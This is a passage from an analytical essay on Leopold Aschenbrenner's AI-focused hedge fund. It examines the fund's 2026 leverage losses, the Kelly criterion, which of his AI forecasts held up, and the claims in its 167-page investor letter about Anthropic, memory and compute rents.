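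The fund's main hedge, its short positions in software, also lost money. Over the same weeks, Workday rose 37%, Adobe and Intuit 28% each, and Salesforce 20%. The fund's full list of shorts is not public, but press reports name Adobe, Intuit and Salesforce among them.

Suppose a fund with $100 of capital owns $250 of AI suppliers and is short $150 of software. If the whole market falls by 15%, the fund loses $37.50 on the suppliers and makes $22.50 on the shorts, for a net loss of $15. If the suppliers fall by 15% while software rises by 15%, it loses $60. The shorts reduce its losses in a general crash but increase its bet on AI. In July investors became less sure that AI spending would pay off, which was bad for companies that rent out chips but good for the software companies that AI was expected to replace. Traders who had to close their shorts then bought back software shares, which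 pushed prices up further.

### Betting "full Kelly"

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet when the odds are in your favour. For a bet that pays even money, the fraction to stake is *f* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the right stake is 20% of your money on each toss, and over many tosses your money typically grows by about 2% a toss. If you stake 40%, it shrinks very slightly, and if you stake 60%, it typically shrinks by about 8% a toss, even though the odds are still in your favour.

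For shares, the usual approximation is *f* = (*μ* − *r*)/*σ*², where *f* is total exposure as a multiple of capital, *μ* is the expected yearly return, *r* is the cost of borrowing and *σ* is volatility, roughly the size of a typical yearly swing. Suppose a portfolio of AI suppliers has a volatility of 60% and an investor expects its yearly return to exceed the cost of borrowing by 30 percentage points. Then *f* is 0.30/0.36, or about 0.83, so the investor shouldn't borrow. At the same volatility, fourfold exposure would need an expected yearly return 144 percentage points above the cost of borrowing.

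Aschenbrenner may well have expected something like that, given his remark that pricing in AGI could return 100 times the money. The Kelly formula uses the investor's own estimate of their edge, so anyone who overestimates it will bet too much even if they follow the formula exactly. Many professionals bet half or a quarter of the Kelly amount for this reason.

The Free Press says that on Wall Street "full Kelly" means chasing the maximum return with no regard for risk. The mathematical definition is stricter, and a bettor who follows it stops well short of staking everything on a risky bet. Varma accuses the fund of going far beyond Kelly. He is probably right, but outsiders can't show it because they don't know the fund's actual exposure and have no honest estimate of its expected returns.

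### Which forecasts held up

The losses are weak evidence of whether the essays were right about AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checks the essays' forecasts against evidence up to 21 May 2026 and finds that most of the claims about technology and infrastructure were on course, but most of the political ones weren't.

Power is the best example of a constraint that the essays predicted correctly, though they underestimated it. They allowed about two years for a gas plant, but the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years, and manufacturers were sold out through 2027. Technology companies also turned to gas despite their climate pledges, as Aschenbrenner had urged. Meta ordered ten gas plants for a single data-centre project in Louisiana, and developers across the United States were planning more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity.

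Capital spending has run ahead of his projections. By late November 2026 Witt, in the New Yorker profile that Varun quotes, could list as having already happened the prediction that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defence budget by 2027. Witt's list also includes AI outperforming people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, and traditional software firms struggling. (The software forecast shows how far a business trend can part from a share price, since anyone short of those firms in July lost money on it.)

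The political forecasts did badly. By May 2026 the leading labs hadn't merged into a national project, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. Washington had loosened the chip export controls that Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten, and had approved large chip sales to the Gulf, where he had feared the clusters would be built. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right about the national project. He was also very optimistic that researchers could keep advanced AI under control. Dubach thinks this looks the worst of all his forecasts in hindsight, but none of the fund's trades depended on it.

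The revenue forecast is harder to judge. In the essays' extrapolation, a company like Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. With revenue doubling every six months, it would be at about $71 billion at the end of March. The highest estimate that spring for any one company was about $60 billion, which is about six weeks behind. OpenAI, whose growth Aschenbrenner had extrapolated, was at a little over $25 billion, about nine months behind. Either way, the forecast was decent for an extrapolation he called very naive, but an investor with a margin loan can be forced to sell during a nine-month delay.

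Aschenbrenner told the New Yorker that his errors came from things going faster than he had expected. This is true of capital spending, but his political forecasts mostly failed because governments acted differently than he had predicted, and revenue, if anything, came later than he had forecast.

The wider economy hasn't sped up either. Lutz cites the New Yorker's figures: US output is on track to grow by about 3% in 2026, against the 10% or more that Aschenbrenner has predicted, and workers who use AI said in August that it saved them about 2% of their time. Unemployment was 4.1% in October. At his own firm, he says, two employees do the work of about 60 software engineers. That gap looks much like the slow adoption acknowledged in a footnote to the essays. It doesn't refute the essays, because they put AGI in 2027 and the surge in growth after that, but it is hard to say that things are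 going faster.

Bond investors don't expect the surge soon. Real yields on ten-year US government bonds were about 2% in mid-2024 and between 2.0% and 2.4% in May 2026, far below the 10% that the "big bond short" was meant to profit from.

### Bad borrowing or a thesis without dates

A sympathetic reading is that Aschenbrenner had a sound thesis but took on too much debt. The best evidence is that the shares Citadel had bought rebounded by more than 20% the following day, according to press reports that Varma cites. Citadel's main fund had been up less than half a percent for July a few days before the purchase, and Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie report that it finished the month up 6%. With less debt, Situational Awareness would have kept those shares and made the gain itself.

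The rebound is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks, because prices often recover once a forced seller has finished, whatever the companies are worth. AI shares also fell again in October over the same doubts about valuations and spending. Borrowing doesn't explain why the shares fell in the first place. Someone who bought SanDisk or Bloom Energy shares with their own money at the end of June was down about 50% four weeks later.

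The other reading is that the thesis had no timeline for prices to follow. The essays give dates for chips, power and spending, then go straight to the claim that the market hasn't priced them in. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor who specialises in valuing companies, wrote a post-mortem in August, which Knab (2026) summarises in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*. Damodaran argues that a confident investor has to believe three things: that they have judged a company's value more accurately than other investors, that its price will eventually move to match, and that this will happen before they have to sell. The essays make a case for the first, assume the second and offer almost nothing on the third. The third matters most to an investor who has borrowed, because a lender can force a sale before the price corrects, which Damodaran calls "truncation risk".

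He does not dispute the AI thesis and thinks that with less debt the fund would have lost money in July but survived. He also suspects that momentum explains much of both the rise and the fall. If so, the 439% gain was not strong evidence that investors were coming to share Aschenbrenner's view of AGI.

The second reading seems stronger to me, mainly because it explains why the borrowing was a mistake even for someone who believed every forecast in the essays. A thesis that runs to 2030 and makes no prediction for next month can be a reason to own the shares, but not to buy them with a loan that a bank can call in tomorrow. According to the New York Times, one investor who heard Aschenbrenner's pitch asked what he would do if the AI revolution didn't arrive as hoped, and didn't get a detailed answer.

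## What does the fund expect now, and how strong is the case?

On 24 November 2026 Aschenbrenner sent investors the fund's fifth letter, which at 167 pages is slightly longer than the essays. The Wall Street Journal reported the quarter's loss the next day, and a stock analyst later posted the whole letter online, according to Dina. Aschenbrenner now expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, whereas the essays said only that it would arrive by the end of the decade. He told the New Yorker that 2027 is "the last year that anything in modern life still feels a little normal", a remark quoted at the top of ponder's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I*.

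### Three years of progress in one

The fund still starts from the view that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with chips and algorithms contributing equally. It now also claims that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress.

In *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an account for the Chinese news service Tencent Tech, 晓静 (2026) reports the evidence Aschenbrenner takes from the labs. For every hour a researcher works at Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours. At OpenAI, agents work about eight days for each day a human works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI-assisted research.

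METR's estimate is the most useful of these because it measures how fast the models improve, while counts of agent hours and lines of code measure activity. Anthropic's engineers merge more than 45 times as much code as in 2024 and OpenAI's 5.1 times as much, according to *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), a claim-by-claim commentary published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's research has sped up nine times as much as OpenAI's.

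Aschenbrenner concludes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as they used to, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The two figures are consistent, because chips and algorithms each add 0.5 OOMs in a normal year. Doubling the algorithmic rate therefore raises the yearly total from 1 OOM to 1.5, and tripling it raises the total to 2. For 2027, the fund's model predicts two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. If chips keep adding 0.5 OOMs, three years' worth would require 2.5 OOMs from algorithms, which is five times the old rate. The present algorithmic speed-up would have to roughly double, and average that level over the whole year.

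He concedes the main difficulty, which is that AI can write fifty times as much code but the number of experiments may only double, because each one needs scarce chips and some of the work still needs human judgement. He thinks these limits will slow the acceleration without stopping it. But if experiments double and progress has to increase fivefold, researchers (human or AI) must get 2.5 times as much progress from each experiment. AI may be good at choosing experiments, but the amount of code it writes is not evidence of that.

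The fund expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. It expects automated researchers better than any human by the end of that year. From 2028, it expects AI to design chips and robots to help build the factories and data centres. But *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), mentions a note in which Aschenbrenner admits that the automation curve is a hypothesis. He assumed its shape instead of fitting it to measurements, and the June and November dates follow from that assumption.

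The commentator at 虎嗅网 objects that Aschenbrenner is extending straight lines on a logarithmic chart, using numbers the companies report about themselves. This is a little unfair for agent hours, which rose from 0.2 to 19 per human hour between February and the end of August. He projects 49 by December, which would be much slower percentage growth. The objection is stronger when he moves from hours worked to research automated, because he has no series of measurements to extend there.

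### A trillion dollars of revenue

Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined run-rate revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. His base case for Anthropic at the end of 2027 is $600–780 billion, while by his tally other investors expect $120–200 billion.

He says those expectations allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress. The labs' revenue has grown about fourfold a year, so *x* years of normal progress should multiply it by 4 to the power *x*. Growing from $81 billion to $120 billion would then take about 0.3 of a year, and growing to $200 billion would take about 0.65, which is close to his range. Three years of progress would multiply revenue by 64. His self-described naive model gives the two labs $6.3 trillion, and he gets about $2 trillion after allowing for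 slow adoption, so $1 trillion is cautious within his framework.

Aschenbrenner presents the 0.3 to 0.6 figure as what the market has priced in, but it comes from revenue forecasts. An investor could expect a full year of technical progress, or three, and still forecast $200 billion in revenue if they thought customers would adopt slowly or competition would force prices down. The fourfold rule also comes from years when revenue started near zero. Anthropic has since gone public, with a first-day value of $1.28 trillion. By his estimate, the company trades at about 9.3 times the 2027 revenue that analysts expect and less than twice the revenue he expects. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a summary of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged, and the difference between those two multiples is a fair measure of that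 gap.

One of his two routes to the trillion is for AI to earn revenue across all kinds of white-collar jobs. Those jobs pay about $30 trillion a year worldwide, so AI companies would need a little over 3% of that. Coding already brings in about $90 billion a year, equal to some 15% of American pay in software, IT and data science. But he also thinks coding runs 12 to 18 months ahead of other office work. On that schedule, other office work would reach coding's current level between November 2027 and May 2028, and a delay of a few months would push most of the revenue past his deadline.

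The other route is depth: 50,000 people who each use $20 million of Claude a year also make $1 trillion. They would be only 0.03% of the American workforce. The pattern is Anthropic itself, where use averages about $2.2 million a month per person at list prices, or $26 million a year. Anthropic doesn't pay list prices, however. He puts its gross margin on running models for customers at 85–86%, so $26 million of use costs it something like $4 million to supply. (If it could have sold the same capacity to customers, it gives up more than that.)

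Aschenbrenner's own fund is a better test because it pays for the AI it uses. It runs hundreds of copies of Claude on a shared task board, and in mid-November it was spending at a rate of about $18 million a year, or $600,000 for each of its roughly 30 employees. So the whole firm, run by one of the most convinced users of AI, counts as roughly one of the 50,000, and it would take about 50,000 such firms to reach the trillion. 凤凰网 restates the claim as 50,000 businesses, which is easier to imagine but no longer a tiny fraction of the workforce.

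### The price of an hour of computing

An H100 draws about a kilowatt, so its hourly rent in dollars is roughly its revenue per kilowatt-hour. Aschenbrenner treats one H100 as about equal to a human brain and argues that its rent should follow the value of the work it does. A professional who earns $200,000 for 2,000 hours costs $100 an hour, and a chip that did the same work could in principle rent for nearly as much. He thinks the market expects revenue of $1.66 per kilowatt-hour in 2029, while he forecasts $26 that year and eventually hundreds of dollars.

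He reports that short-term H100 rents have risen from $1–2 an hour to more than $5, and estimates that in October SpaceX raised the price of the computing it rents to Anthropic by about 60%. That contract covers some 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.27 per chip per hour. But 凤凰网 cites a settlement price of $3.10 from the data firm Ornn on 25 November, and traders on the betting site Polymarket put the H100's rent in December 2028 at $2.16. The Polymarket price counts less against him because the H100 will be an old chip by then, and newer ones do more work with the same power.

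A larger problem with the forecast is that such high rents would lead everyone able to build a data centre to build one, and rents would then fall. At the essays' prices, an installed H100 costs about $50,000. Rented continuously, it would earn that back in 80 days at $26 an hour, or in ten days at $200. Rents can stay that high only if shortages of memory, power or factory capacity hold back supply for years, and those shortages would also slow the progress that is meant to make each chip so valuable.

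### Where the money is now

The fund began buying Anthropic shares in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion, and at the flotation price the investment had gained about 14.8 times. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the stake at an estimated $5 billion shortly before the listing. The fund then managed a little over $10 billion, so nearly half of its money was in Anthropic.

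Aschenbrenner compares the leading labs to makers of jet engines, who keep their pricing power while airlines compete away their own profits. He says Anthropic's margin is 42% after paying for training. But its prospectus reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The next quarter's growth rate implies that second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, which makes the operating margin about 8%. The 42% must leave out some costs or cover a later period.

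Anthropic has also promised to buy about $900 billion of computing, eleven times its October run-rate. This doesn't worry him, though it probably should a little. Anthropic could easily meet the commitments if its annual revenue reached $700 billion, but at $150 billion they would equal six years of revenue. The fund has paid off its own lenders, but it has put half its money into a company with very large fixed obligations.

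The case for memory is that reasoning models and teams of agents have to hold far more text and intermediate work than a chatbot does. A shortage of faster memory also pushes AI companies towards flash storage, which explains the fund's SanDisk position in a way the essays did not. The fund bought SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share. The price rose to 2.9 million won, then lost nearly two-thirds of that gain. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, fell about 80%. Aschenbrenner says these companies trade at one to two times next year's profits and could soon buy back all their shares, leaving the fund among the last outside owners. The shares would be very cheap if those profits arrive, but memory has always been a business of booms and gluts, and its shares tend to look cheapest just before profits collapse.

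The third bet is on companies that rent out computing. At the end of September the largest disclosed holding was $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian provider, followed by call options covering $389 million of Bloom Energy and $333 million of Nebius. The website FourWeekMBA checked some of the letter's figures against company filings. Aschenbrenner writes that Nvidia guarantees SharonAI at least $4.9 billion of revenue. According to SharonAI's filing, the guarantee is for at most $4.88 billion, depending on delivery and on how much of the time the machines run. He also writes that Anthropic has more than $200 billion of cash, but its accounts showed $131.9 billion at the end of September. The flotation may explain part of the gap.

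Electricity still matters, but it is no longer the main constraint. Apart from its Bloom options, the fund now bets on the power shortage mostly through computing companies whose chips already have power, such as IREN and Nebius. Aschenbrenner says that IREN, Nebius and CoreWeave trade at only 1 to 1.2 times the value of the capacity they run or have under contract.

### Why Nvidia would lose

Aschenbrenner expects about 400 companies in the S&P 500 to end up worth little. By his figures, American non-financial companies are worth about $77 trillion, of which $28 trillion is physical assets, $5 trillion is intellectual property on the books, and $44 trillion is not on any balance sheet. That last $44 trillion comes from engineers' knowledge, software, brands and management, which he thinks superintelligence will reproduce cheaply.

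Nvidia is his main example. Part of its protection is CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its chips. At Anthropic's investor presentations, co-founder Tom Brown said Claude had got Anthropic's software running on AMD chips in three days, a job that once took dozens of engineers months. Aschenbrenner still expects Nvidia to sell more chips over the next year or two than analysts forecast, but he doesn't think the company can last more than a few years in its present form.

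This is consistent once the valuation accounts for how long a company will last. Suppose a company earns $1 a share this year, its profits grow 50% a year, and after five years it is worthless. It earns about $13 a share in total, so a buyer who paid $30 loses more than half the money despite the growth. A memory maker priced at twice its annual profits earns back that price before it becomes obsolete. He applies the same reasoning to TSMC, which he thinks could earn its market value several times over before AI-designed factories replace it. He also expects bonds, property and gold to do badly (gold because robots will start mining asteroids in the early 2030s), but the *Mona Lisa* to keep its value.

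The obvious objection is that Anthropic's value, like Nvidia's, lies in software and clever engineers, so if AI can copy Nvidia's advantages, a rival lab can use it to copy Anthropic's. The investor Gavin Baker, who liked the letter, said that all three of the fund's bets need the leading labs to remain few and able to set prices. Aschenbrenner replies that old models do become cheap, but each new one can do work that no earlier model could, and the lab with the best AI researchers pulls further ahead. This could well be true if the labs keep their best models to themselves. But Nvidia also brings out better products every year, and it can pay to use Claude to help design them. Aschenbrenner needs a reason why a lead would grow in models but disappear in chips, and the only good one available is that labs can keep their best models secret.

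### New rules, and talk of a relaunch

Aschenbrenner wrote to investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and closed to new money. It has a new compliance chief and is looking for an experienced chief risk officer. In another interview, quoted by Varun, Aschenbrenner blamed "an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards people in finance and said the market had humbled the firm.

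Suspending the shorts makes sense given his account of July. 晓静 reports that the fund held about $1.60 of long positions and $1 of shorts for each dollar of capital, much less than the fourfold leverage reported in the press. A 40% fall in the longs would by itself have cost 64% of the capital. The fund had shorted the American memory maker Micron to protect its Korean and Japanese holdings, but Micron fell much less than they did. It had also shorted IT outsourcing companies, whose shares rose along with software stocks.

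The new rules may not last. Five days before the letter, Hedgeweek summarised a Financial Times report that Aschenbrenner was discussing a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with banks and investors, with renewed borrowing and a fundraising in 2027. Neither plan was final. In the letter he says he expects to short again one day and may borrow again, at lower levels. Whether he keeps his "never" pledge therefore depends on how much the fund borrows next time, and the fund has published no limit that investors could hold him to.

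The reported gain of 88.5% for the year covers only the period to 30 September, and AI shares fell sharply in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports falls of 58% for SharonAI, 41% for IREN and 35% for Nebius, and SharonAI lost another 11% in November. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held these shares. In mid-October, Voss (2026) speculated in *Drei Monate nach dem Firesale* about a second margin call, but the fund has no loans, so no lender could make one. If the fund kept every SharonAI share, it lost about $276 million on them, under 3% of its assets. If its call options expired worthless, it lost what it paid for them. The new rules seem to have worked here, but Anthropic is now listed, so half of the portfolio has a price that can fall every day.

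### Factories, grids and dates

虎嗅网's *股神崩了，还想让世界跟着崩* (2026) repeats a complaint by the finance blog Zero Hedge that Aschenbrenner overlooks supply chains and physical limits. For example, he expects AI to undercut Eli Lilly's patents, but a new drug would still need clinical trials and a licensed factory. A rival to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, would have to recreate its supply chain. New data centres still face long waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections. If chips stopped contributing half an order of magnitude of progress each year, algorithms would have to improve six times as fast as normal to deliver three years of progress in 2027.

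He answers that AI and robots will loosen these limits from 2028. That can't help with a forecast for 2027, but chips already ordered might be enough for it. His prediction that ASML and Lilly will be destroyed within a few years relies on robots that do not yet exist rebuilding industries at a speed no one has seen. This is by far the weakest part of the letter. The fund isn't currently short those companies, so it loses nothing if they survive.

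Funding could run short before the supply of machines does. The commentator at 虎嗅网 cites a warning from the head of the Bank for International Settlements that the largest technology companies now invest more than their operations bring in and increasingly borrow the rest. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years. The commentator also points out that Aschenbrenner has left out his own prediction of a government AI project in 2027 or 2028. If the government took over the labs then, Anthropic's shareholders might not receive the profits he forecasts.

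*AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Elon Musk mocked the fund's name and then called the predictions directionally correct. Musk added that the timing of an investment matters enormously on an exponential curve with violent swings. Aschenbrenner has a better answer to this than he had in 2024. Without loans, the fund can wait, and he now gives a deadline by which prices should move. He writes that within a year either the fund or the market will be very embarrassed.

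Anthropic's accounts will give an early indication. To go from $81 billion in October 2026 to $600 billion at the end of 2027, its run-rate has to double about every five months. At a steady pace, it would reach roughly $255 billion by June 2027. Steady growth to $200 billion, the top of what other investors expect, would put it at about $135 billion that month. A figure near $135 billion wouldn't quite refute him, since he expects growth to speed up in the second half of the year.
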